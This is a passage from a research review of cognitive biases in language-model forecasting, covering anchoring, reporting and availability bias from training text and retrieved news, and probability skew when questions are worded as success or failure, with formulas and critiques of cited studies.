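For probabilities, precision is easier to think of as a number of past cases. If a forecast carries as much information as $n$ observed cases, and the forecaster treats the anchor as though it summarised another $k$, the index is $k/(n+k)$. If the forecaster treats the anchor as equivalent to five cases, a forecast equivalent to 20 cases has an index of 0.20. For a question with few precedents, where the forecast might be equivalent to only two cases, the same anchor would have an index of 0.71.

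An uninformative anchor should have a precision of zero, and therefore an index of zero. A positive index shows how much information the forecaster implicitly attributes to the number. The index of 0.36 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment means people treated the wheel as though it were 0.36/0.64, or 56%, as informative as everything they knew about the United Nations. Claude Sonnet 5.5's index of 0.49 for the "reliable" source would mean it gave the source about as much weight as its own knowledge. This is a rough reading, because an average over questions mixes facts the model knows well with facts it doesn't know at all.

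Bose's results match the two extremes of the formula. The index was zero on known facts, where the model's own precision is high, and close to 1 on invented quantities. Assigning the model a persona made no difference on known facts, and naming the anchoring experiment in the prompt did not weaken the effect on invented quantities. People usually fall between these extremes because they rely partly on the anchor and partly on what they know. Most forecasting questions also belong in that middle range, but Bose has not yet tested questions graded by how much the model knows.

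### Confident models resist anchors even when they are wrong

The formula does not include the true answer, so if the formula is correct, a confident model should resist an anchor equally well whether its own answer is right or wrong. Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested a very similar prediction in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, although they did not derive it from the formula.

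They used six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, half from the Llama family and half from the Qwen family, and 50 factual questions from studies of anchoring in people. One question asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The control prompt contains only the question, while the anchored prompts begin by stating that a slot machine stopped on 64 or on 79. Instead of letting the model write an answer, Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability that it assigned to each of nine candidate ages between 64 and 79. They defined certainty as the highest of these nine probabilities in the control prompt. To measure the effect of the anchor, they used the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

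$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left|P(y_i \mid \text{control}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchored})\right|$$

The distance is the share of probability that the anchor moves from some answers to others. If the anchor moves 10 percentage points from the answer 78 to the answer 64, the distance is 0.10.

Models moved less when they were more certain. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the distance they moved was about 0.04 smaller, or 0.05 after accounting for differences between models and questions. Once Owusu and Feldman controlled for certainty, the accuracy of the original answer made no detectable difference. The main results held when they extended the set to 99 questions.

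This is good support for the precision formula, but a much cruder mechanism, a constant push towards any recent number, would produce the same pattern. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities, and adding a fixed amount to one answer's score changes its probability less when another answer already scores much higher. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the anchor adds 1 to the score of the nearer one. If the two start out equally likely, the nearer answer rises from 50% to 73%. If it starts at 5%, it rises only to about 12.5%. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, where evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. So the link between confidence and resistance does not show that the model has assessed how reliable the slot machine is.

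High anchors had more effect than low ones in nearly all the models, even after adjustment for certainty and accuracy, although the formula gives both the same weight. If forecasting models share this asymmetry, irrelevant numbers would tend to raise risk estimates rather than cancel out. The evidence so far comes from small models answering factual questions, and the size of the asymmetry may depend on which candidate answers the researchers offer.

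The total variation distance also counts movement in any direction. In the two base models, which have only learned to predict text, the average estimate moved towards the anchor at least 92% of the time. In the versions trained to follow instructions, it did so 78 to 86% of the time after a high anchor but only 50 to 64% after a low one, where chance would give 50%. Low anchors therefore changed these models' estimates without reliably moving them towards the anchor. Some of the change may come from the added sentence about the slot machine rather than the number in it, because the control prompt omits the whole sentence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* uses a control that keeps the sentence and masks only the number, which would separate the two effects.

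Owusu and Feldman suggest using a model's confidence to flag answers that an anchor could easily shift, which doesn't require knowing the true answer. This should be useful for forecasting, but confidence in an estimate is different from how close the estimate is to 0 or 100%. A model can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in its own answer of 3% for a new kind of cyberattack. The second answer should be much easier to shift, but a flag that treats extreme forecasts as confident would miss it.

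### Where the anchor acts inside the model

*Anchors in the Machine* studied six open models and also measured anchoring from output probabilities, with several alternative questions and pairs of anchors in case the models had memorised the famous ones. Anchors mostly shifted the probabilities in the expected direction, by amounts that varied widely between models. The study then asked how much the part of the prompt that contains the anchor contributes to the probability of an answer. It divided the prompt into fields and calculated a quantity from game theory called the Banzhaf value:

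$$B_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S}\left[v(S \text{ with anchor}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of fields, $S$ runs over every combination of the other fields, and $v$ is the log-probability of the answer when the prompt contains only those fields. The result is the average effect of adding the anchor field. This effect varied between prompts, and it wasn't necessarily larger in models with a clear anchoring effect, possibly because a field can affect an answer independently of the size of its number, for example by making it clear that the answer should be a percentage. Such an effect would count towards the Banzhaf value but would cancel out in a comparison of high and low anchors.

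*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* used activation patching to find where in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, the number matters. In this technique, researchers run the model normally and save its internal activations, then run it again with corrupted input that changes the answer. Next, they repeat the corrupted run but restore the saved activations for a single word at a single layer. If this brings back much of the original answer, those activations were important for producing it.

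On the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered more in the attention modules, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another, than in the feed-forward modules, which process each word separately. In both, they had influence only in layers before the middle of the network. The model's own answer to the comparison, "higher" or "lower", had almost no influence on its later estimate. The anchor's presence in the text therefore seems to shift the estimate more than any commitment to the first answer does.

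The study concludes that anchoring is shallow, arising from early associations between words that later processing can dilute. The evidence may be too weak for that conclusion. The study traced only ten questions, all chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them. Activation patching is also likely to make an input word's effect appear concentrated in the early layers. Once the attention modules have copied information about the anchor to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, restoring the activations at the anchor's own position has little effect, even though the copied information could still influence the answer in later layers.

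*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* looks for a circuit, a set of connected components that carries the anchoring effect through the network. Patching every connection separately would take too long, so the paper uses attribution patching, a faster approximation that ranks many components and connections by their likely influence. A full circuit would be more informative than a list of layers because it could show, for example, whether the network processes the anchor and the model's knowledge of the answer separately and combines them only near the end, as one might expect if the model weighs one against the other.

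Models' written reasoning offers another clue, although it may not reflect how they reach their answers. On questions where DeepSeek-R1 showed no obvious anchoring, it also mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning. The SynAnchors study interprets this as a sign that thinking about other information dilutes the anchor's effect. But the model may equally have known more about those questions, which would give it less reason to mention the anchor and make its answers harder to move.

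### What post-training changes

Post-training appears to change how a model's certainty relates to its resistance to anchors. When Owusu and Feldman pooled results from the two base models, certainty hardly predicted resistance. The relationship was significantly stronger in the instruction-tuned models and in the distilled models, which were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

Differences in scale may explain much of this. Certainty predicted resistance to anchoring about as well in the Llama base model as in its instruction-tuned version, and more weakly in the Qwen base model. Owusu and Feldman suggest that certainty is scaled differently in the two base models, so a maximum probability of 0.4, for example, means something different in each, and pooling them hides the pattern. Post-training may bring the scales closer together, which would make certainty a more useful warning sign across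 models without making any one of them less prone to anchoring.

The comparison provides little evidence about which kind of post-training is responsible. Unlike the other two Qwen models, the distilled one is derived from a version specialised in mathematics, and it showed the weakest link between certainty and resistance among the post-trained models. Owusu and Feldman also measured only each model's output probabilities, so changes to the internal circuits can only be inferred.

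### Bias or a reasonable reading of the prompt?

These shifts could mean that language models have picked up a human bias from human text, or that they reasonably assume a number in a prompt is there for a reason. People make the same assumption in conversation, where an irrelevant remark just before a question would be odd. Most numbers in real prompts do have a purpose. For instance, a grader may see the score that another system gave earlier. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this kind of information.

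Bose gives the two interpretations equal weight for invented quantities, where the anchor is the only figure available. The SynAnchors results fit the second better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B reacted much less to slot machines than to comparison questions, but they should have reacted about as much to both if models drifted towards any number in the prompt. The two kinds of question use different thresholds, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap for Qwen3-235B is large, at 5% for slot machines and 33% for comparison questions.

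The base models are harder to explain as cooperative readers, because they moved towards the slot machine's number almost every time without any training in answering users' requests. A base model predicts what comes next in a text, and numbers that appear close together in ordinary writing are often related. For example, a report that mentions a 64-year-old is more likely than most to mention other people in their sixties. Giving some weight to the last number may therefore improve the model's predictions on average, even though it is a mistake when the number comes from a slot machine. If so, anchoring in these models would be like the heuristics Tversky and Kahneman described in people, which usually work but sometimes lead to errors. The model would not need to have copied a human bias or to judge why the number is there.

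We can tell a fixed habit from a sensible assumption by stating that the number is worthless and checking whether it still affects the answer. In people it often does. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes an experiment by Englich and colleagues (2006) in which experienced legal professionals rolled two dice and then chose sentences closer to the number they had rolled. In Jhang's data, by contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 largely ignored numbers that the prompt called random, but gave substantial weight to the same numbers when they came from a source it called reliable. For these two models, a sensible assumption is the better explanation, at least for factual questions. For the small open models, the slot-machine results point to a real bias.

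Forecasting prompts seldom label numbers so clearly. A news summary about the risk of a port closure may mention that a strike closed 60% of another country's terminals, or that a company's shares fell 5%, and the model has to decide for itself whether either figure is relevant. Jhang's experiment tests whether models can follow a label, which is easier than recognising an irrelevant number without one. The SynAnchors comparison questions are closer to the unlabelled case, and even the best models of 2025 showed obvious anchoring on about a third of them.

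## Do models overrate events that are much written about?

A language model learns about the world from text, and people write far more about plane crashes than about safe landings. This could distort a forecast in two ways. The training text may skew the model's estimate of how common an event is, and the sheer amount of news that a forecasting program retrieves may push the estimate up. Small models have made both errors. Larger models seem to overcome part of the first. The effect of the second on the best current systems is harder to measure, because news also contains information that a forecaster needs.

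### Reporting bias in training text

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, trace it to the conversational convention that people rarely state what everyone knows. Hardly anyone writes that a person breathed, but murders make the news, so word counts alone would suggest that people murder more often than they breathe. The bias also affects hazards. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

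Shwartz and Choi tested whether three small models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) correct for the difference between how often events are written about and how often they happen. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do or undergo various things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They then gave the models incomplete sentences such as "The person is" and recorded the probability of each verb as the missing word. The models' estimates were more accurate than raw word counts for some common actions, including blinking and eating, but less accurate for breathing and thinking. The models also exaggerated some rare events, such as dying, even more than the word counts did. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia and its many biographies of dead people, overrated dying, while RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overrated murder and arrest.

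The probability of a word is not a stated belief about frequency, though. A model that completes "The person is" with "killed" may be correctly predicting what a writer would say. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what models learn from text than of what a chatbot would answer if asked for a murder rate. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests a consequence closer to forecasting. Text hardly ever describes impossible events, so models correctly give them a low probability. But text describes unlikely events too often, which may be why models are worse at telling them apart from likely ones.

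Larger models are less affected by how often something is written about, at least for simple facts. The phrase "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, presumably because yellow bananas are not worth remarking on. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that small models amplified this kind of reporting bias about the colours of objects by around 5% on average. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that appears most often next to the object's name gives the right answer 44% of the time, and the small models did no better. The largest version of GPT-3 got 82% right and Google's PaLM 81%, both after seeing five worked examples. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's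 judgments, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell.

Colours are easier to judge than risks, however, because a model only has to pick the typical colour, and some texts state it outright. To judge how dangerous motorcycles are, it needs the number of people who ride them as well as the number who crash. If a hazard is old and well documented, the model's training data may include an official report with such figures. For a new kind of cyberattack, there may be no published base rate, so the model has little except the coverage to go on. Reporting bias is therefore most likely to persist in forecasts of new risks, which are the forecasts people most need.

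### Tests on wars, diseases and other risks

If Lichtenstein's experiment on causes of death were repeated with a language model, the model could do well by recalling the mortality statistics or the original results, since both are in the training text. Forecasting armed conflict is a better test because the answers are harder to recall. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared 22 countries by the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o received only a country's name and a 30-day period, and predicted whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level.

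The models predicted escalation mainly in the countries with the least coverage per event, the opposite of what would happen if they overrated events that are much written about. Llama answered "yes" in all 210 cases from the seven least covered countries, and GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases from the four most covered ones.

Nemkova concludes that the models categorise countries instead of forecasting. The study's design partly explains this, because a model without information about recent events has little reason to change its answer from month to month. GPT-4o's constant "no" was also usually right. Deaths escalated in only 5 of those 120 cases, partly because two of the four countries, Poland and Belarus, have almost no armed conflict. Llama's constant "yes" was usually wrong, since only 53 of its 210 cases escalated. It may have answered according to whether a country was already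 violent, not whether violence was about to rise. Llama therefore overrated the risk, but the amount of coverage doesn't explain the error.

In a second condition, the prompt also listed the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. Nemkova reports that this made the forecasts worse, as measured by a score that gives no credit for a correct "no". The published figures imply that GPT-4o's "yes" answers for the least covered countries fell from about 145 to 43, much closer to the 53 escalations that occurred. But the data did not make the model better at identifying which months were dangerous. Only about a fifth of its "yes" answers were right in either condition, while picking cases at random would have been right 25% of the time.

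Other risk judgments don't show a consistent pattern of overrating:

- **Cybersecurity:** Breaches get plenty of press, but in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated the risk in 18 scenarios lower than human respondents did. The true risks are unknown, so the humans may have been the ones who were wrong.
- **Disease:** *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* gave a language model and 553 clinicians the same patient descriptions. The model's median probability of pneumonia before any test was 72%, when the reference range was 25 to 42%. The clinicians' median was even higher, at 80%. Medical writing is full of patients who turned out to have the disease, which could explain both errors, but so could judging by how closely the symptoms match a typical case.
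- **Press freedom:** Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, found that six models rated most of 180 countries as less free than experts did, and that the gap was widest for the freest countries. They suggest that a free press publishes more criticism of its own country, so the training text makes free countries look worse. They did not test this. A model that is unsure of the scores might also pull them all towards the middle, which would lower the highest ones most.

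### Recent examples and ease of recall

A researcher can also make an outcome more available by adding a recent example of it to the prompt, as Malberg and colleagues did in their availability items. GPT-4o's average score on these items was 0.13, which is the score for a rise from 20% to 23% on their scale, compared with 0.60 for anchoring. Availability ranked 17th of the 30 biases by average score across all models.

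A rise of that size could be sensible or a mild bias, depending on how much evidence the original estimate rests on. Suppose an estimate of 20% rests on the equivalent of 26 similar cases, and the outcome occurred in 5.2 of them. One more case with that outcome raises the estimate to 6.2/27, or 23%. If the estimate rested on 100 cases, the same example should add less than one percentage point.

Psychologists usually mean something more specific by availability. Huang and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, which found that people respond to how easy it feels to recall examples, not only to the examples themselves. People who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, apparently because finding twelve was difficult. A language model has no such feeling, so the concept applies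 to it only in the sense that the number of examples in the training text or the prompt influences its output.

In a language model, the closest equivalent to ease of recall may be the probability of an answer's words. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that models will be sensitive to this probability even in tasks with a single correct answer, because they learned by predicting text. Jones and Steinhardt tested a similar idea on the code-writing model Codex in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022). They expected Codex to wrongly produce solutions that are more common in its training data. In one example, it should have written code that added the inputs and squared the total, but its code squared each input before adding them.

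Other studies use "availability" in still other senses. Suri and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), tested whether ChatGPT preferred easily accessible information to more relevant information in the same prompt. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* includes Tversky and Kahneman's question about whether the letter R is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. People tend to choose the first position because words are easier to recall by their initial letter. A model's training data may include textbooks that discuss the question, and the model processes text in fragments rather than letters, so its answer is little guide to how it would judge a risk. A result on any one of these tests is weak evidence about results on the others.

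### Do models make the same errors as people?

If people and models learn about the world from the same coverage, they might overrate the same kinds of events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this in Metaculus questions. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) answered 568 yes-or-no questions without search. On average, each model overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

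For a subset of questions, Spiro then calculated the models' and the human crowd's average errors in each of five categories. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when people could not have been copying it, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. Both overestimated technology questions most, by 25 points. Spiro interprets this to mean that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

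The evidence for this is weak. The correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The technology category contains only 16 questions, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.55. On questions that resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only about 60 of them.

Another problem with this comparison is that each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. If an unusually large share of the 16 technology questions happened to resolve as "no", people and models would both appear to have overestimated technology, even if they had nothing else in common. Two forecasters who each give a single probability to every question have perfectly correlated errors. Shared outcomes also inflate Spiro's other main result, a correlation of 0.77 between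 the errors of different models. Spiro also didn't measure how much coverage each topic received, so the study can't link the errors to coverage.

Models' general lean towards "yes" is better supported, and availability may contribute to it. People write forecasting questions about events that are already under discussion, and most of those events don't happen by the deadline. A model that judges an event's probability by how familiar it sounds will give too many of them a probability that is too high.

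### What retrieved news does to a forecast

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how this lean changes when a model also reads the news. They took 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, 15% of which had resolved as "yes", and collected 17.4 million news articles. For each question, their program searched for articles that were online before the forecast date, used a model to rate their relevance, summarised the most relevant and took the median of five forecasts. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, both small and now old. The last column of the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved as "yes" got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that resolved as "no". Random guessing would score 0.50.

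| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, with news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, with news, cautious version | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.74 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.72 |
| Hermes, with news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.75 |

The cautious version uses fewer articles and a prompt that stresses base rates. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127, better than every forecaster in the table. The market prices scored 0.074.

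The news did contain useful information, because both models ranked the questions slightly better with it. Their Brier scores worsened because the forecasts rose overall. The score can be split into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{average forecast} - \text{base rate})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

For Qwen without news, the first part is 0.18², or 0.032, which leaves 0.127 for the second. With news, the first part is 0.34², or 0.116, which leaves 0.134. The general rise therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in the total.

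New information could not justify that rise. News should raise some forecasts and lower others, but a well-calibrated forecaster's average forecast equals the share of events that happen, both before and after reading the news. Qwen's average was already more than twice that share, so good evidence should have lowered it.

Lu and Zhang also tested whether relevant text affects forecasts merely by being present. For each question, they added five balanced articles on its topic to the collection. Average forecasts rose by 0.036 for Qwen, 0.070 for its cautious version and 0.029 for Hermes, and all three Brier scores got worse. Rerunning the basic Qwen forecaster unchanged moved individual forecasts by 0.06 on average, but those movements are random and should nearly cancel out over 500 questions. The rise in average forecasts is probably the cleanest evidence for an availability effect in a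 forecasting system, because the articles were written for the experiment and so their existence was no evidence that the event would happen. Fabricated articles that favoured one outcome moved forecasts considerably more.

How the program combines articles also matters. Forecasting separately from each article and taking the median improved the basic Qwen forecaster's Brier score to 0.222. Lu and Zhang also found large errors where genuine coverage pointed to the wrong outcome, and they suggest that the model treats anything on the topic as strong evidence.

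### Recency, rumour and mistaken identity

Larger models make better use of news, but not reliably. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, once without news and once with up to ten snippets published before the question appeared. With news, the number of correct answers rose from 94 to 99 for GPT-5, but fell from 99 to 94 for GPT-4.1, from 95 to 92 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 94 to 88 for DeepSeek-R1.

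These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Results for particular subjects are even less certain, because each of the six subjects had 25 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by four percentage points. Still, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment fell sharply, from 68% to 40%, and Claude's rise from 48% to 60% on sport suggests that news helps more with some subjects than others.

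Some of the study's Brier scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities matched its answers, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. The likely cause is that the prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence". Some models may have reported confidence in their answer, but the formula needs the probability of "yes". GPT-5's scores look more plausible, and they improved with news in five of the six subjects.

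Karkar and Chopra describe three kinds of error in the models' reasoning:

- **Recency:** One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would close above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model gave this a probability of 0.34, reasoning that the index was struggling to get past 6,000 and had little time left. After reading about record highs and analysts' higher targets, it said 0.54. The index did not get there.
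- **Rumour:** Another question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the answer was "no" with 85% confidence. After headlines saying that tariffs were likely to reach 150%, it became "yes" with 65% confidence, which was wrong.
- **Mistaken identity:** A model correctly expected applications for MATS, an academic programme, to open in March. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to answering about that.

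The tariff forecast shows how strongly a model can overreact. Moving from 15% to 65% multiplies the odds by more than ten, which would be justified only if such headlines were more than ten times as likely when a tariff increase follows as when none does. Predictions of increases that never come are surely more common than that. But Karkar and Chopra chose these examples to illustrate failures, and they don't report how often each kind of failure occurs or how often news corrected a mistake.

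GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer results favour retrieval. The best systems now match superforecasters using search, while the four Claude models that Li, Li and Cong tested without it only slightly beat the base rate. Heavy coverage could still push forecasts upward even when average accuracy is good. A developer could check for this by running the same questions with and without retrieval and comparing both average forecasts with the share of events that happened.

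### One-sided coverage of a war

News can also mislead models through its point of view. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini predicted later prices in 111 prediction markets about the war in Ukraine. Of these markets, 65 were about whether one side would capture a particular place by a deadline. Every prompt included the current price, and some also included English-language news, a price chart, a map of the war and traders' comments.

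On the territorial markets, the models overestimated the later price by an average of 2.0 percentage points without the English-language material and 3.4 points with it. In their reasoning, they wrote about what would follow "if Russia succeeds" 60 times, but never about what would follow if Ukraine did. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias in all three models, although the gains in accuracy were not statistically significant. The English-language material did not worsen forecasts on markets about diplomacy.

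In the study, when the English-language material moved a forecast towards capture, it moved it in the wrong direction 64 to 72% of the time. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was wrong about as often, even though its training data covered the outcomes. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the error comes from the news rather than the models.

They compare these rates with 50%, which may be the wrong benchmark. Only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved as "yes", so most prices must eventually have fallen towards zero, and even upward adjustments made at random would have been wrong more than half the time. That would also explain why a model that knew the outcomes had the same error rate. The increase in the average overestimate is better evidence of bias. The increase is small, and systematic bias accounts for only 2 to 9% of the models' total squared error, but it would shift a whole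 set of forecasts in the same direction.

### When is coverage good evidence?

Availability isn't always misleading. As *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) puts it, the heuristic leads to biased judgments when availability "is not a valid cue". Whether coverage is a valid cue depends on how many articles each event produces:

$$\text{number of articles} = \text{number of events} \times \text{articles per event}$$

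At the average rates Nemkova measured, 100 articles correspond to about 345 conflict events in Myanmar, 24 in Ukraine and fewer than 2 in Israel. Using coverage to compare the amount of conflict in different countries would therefore be badly misleading. It is much more reasonable to compare this month's coverage of Myanmar with last month's, as long as journalists' interest in the country hasn't changed.

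News coverage should raise the forecast probability of an event only to the extent that the coverage is more likely if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose the probability of a strike is 15%, and a report of failed talks is twice as likely when a strike will follow. By Bayes' rule, the report doubles the odds and brings the probability to 26%. If four other outlets reprint the report, the probability should stay at 26%, because the copies add no new evidence. A forecaster that treated all five articles as independent evidence would double the odds five times and arrive at 85%.

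A lack of coverage can also be informative. If a major European port had been closed for a week, newspapers would have reported it, so a thorough search that finds nothing is strong evidence that it stayed open. Finding no reports of fighting in a remote part of Myanmar is much weaker evidence that there was none.

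## Does the wording of a question change the probability?

Language models often give contradictory probabilities when one question asks whether something will happen and another asks whether it won't. The mismatch can be large enough to change a decision about a risk. On real forecasting questions, much of it is random variation between runs. It doesn't show that a model is optimistic or pessimistic, although its best-known label suggests so.

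### Asking about success and failure

In July 2026, Cho and Koshiyama published results for 16 models on the 60 pairs of questions in OptimismBench. Their Skew score is zero if a model's answers for success and failure add up to 100%, and positive if they add up to more.

| Developer | Skew |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, gpt-oss-120b +6.3 |
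| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Claude Opus 4.6 −5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

All 16 scores differ significantly from zero. Smaller models scored about 3 points higher on average. A single pair of questions can go against a model's average. For example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing, a total 8 points short of 100%.

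Translating the questions made little difference overall. Across 17 models, the average Skew was between +6.5 and +8.1 in each of six languages, though Mistral Small's Skew was +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese.

The subject of the question mattered more for some models than for others. On health habits, such as whether someone will keep exercising, GPT-5.4-mini had a Skew of +19.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Skew of −10.2. Because Skew adds together the errors on two questions, the models' answers to either one could differ by only 15 percentage points, rather than the 30 that Cho and Koshiyama report.

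### Optimism or overclaiming?

Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models with positive scores optimistic and the other two pessimistic. They also published separate averages for success and failure for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column below averages the success answer with 100 minus the failure answer.

| Model | Average answer, success | Average answer, failure | Combined chance of success |
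|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | 47% |

Cho and Koshiyama define an optimistic model as one whose average probability is above 50% for success and below 50% for failure, but none of the six models fits this definition. They call Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 optimists, but both average below 50% for success and above 50% for failure, which they define as pessimism. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they call a pessimist, averages below 50% for both.

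The combined figures are all between 46% and 51%. Haiku overclaims and Sonnet underclaims, but both come to 47%. So these models roughly agree about how often things turn out well, and differ mainly in how much probability they give to whichever outcome the question names. Most of them overclaim, which could also help to explain why Spiro's three older models gave "yes" too high a probability on Metaculus questions.

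A wish to please the user probably isn't the cause, because changing the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" moved two models' scores by less than 2 points. A general habit of saying yes doesn't fit well either. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions in English, whether or not "no" meant agreement. Those models were older, though, and choosing a word is a different task from estimating a probability.

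The theory that Zhu and Griffiths proposed for incoherent probabilities in GPT-4 and three other early models can't explain a Skew without a change. In their account, a model behaves as though it had drawn $N$ samples of an event with underlying probability $\theta$ and then mixed in $\beta$ imaginary cases of each outcome. Its average answer is

$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

This pulls every answer towards 50%. But the answers for an event and its opposite still add up to 1, because the formula raises one by as much as it lowers the other. To produce a Skew, the imaginary cases have to be lopsided. If there are $a$ cases in which the named event happens and $b$ in which it doesn't, the two answers exceed 1 by

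$$\frac{a-b}{N+a+b}$$

With ten samples, three imaginary cases for the event and one against, the excess is 2/14, or 14 points, which is close to GPT-5.4-mini's score. A model would fit this description if it started by assuming that events people ask about usually happen.

### A risk question asked both ways

Suppose a shipping company asks a model how likely a cyberattack is to close its main port for more than a week next year, and the model estimates 18%. Another employee asks how likely it is that no cyberattack will close the port for that long next year, and the model estimates 90%, which implies a risk of 10%.

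A closure would cost the company €50 million, and backup capacity that would prevent the loss costs €6 million, so the backup is worth buying if the risk is above 12%. The company should buy it based on the first answer, which implies an expected loss of €9 million, but not based on the second, which implies €5 million. Each employee would see only one confident figure, so neither would have reason to suspect a problem.

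Averaging 18% and 10% gives 14%, so the company buys the backup. If the model overstates its answers to both questions by the same amount, the errors cancel and the average is exactly right. If only one answer is wrong, the average keeps half the error. For example, if the second answer is correct, averaging raises the estimate from 10% to 14%, and the company buys a backup it shouldn't.

The effect of averaging on the Brier score is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the forecast from the first question, $r$ the forecast implied by the second, and $y$ the outcome. Then

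$$\left(\frac{p+r}{2} - y\right)^2 = \frac{(p-y)^2 + (r-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(p-r)^2}{4}$$

The average therefore scores better than picking one of the two wordings at random, and its advantage grows as the two forecasts disagree more. It can still score worse than the better wording alone.

### Forecasting questions and their negations

Researchers have tried this on real forecasting questions since at least 2023. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used pairs such as whether any person, or no person, will be revived from long-term cryopreservation before 2200. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the contradiction as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both answers. If the model gives probability $p$ to an event and $n$ to its negation, the profit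 in their simulated market is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)n}\right)$$

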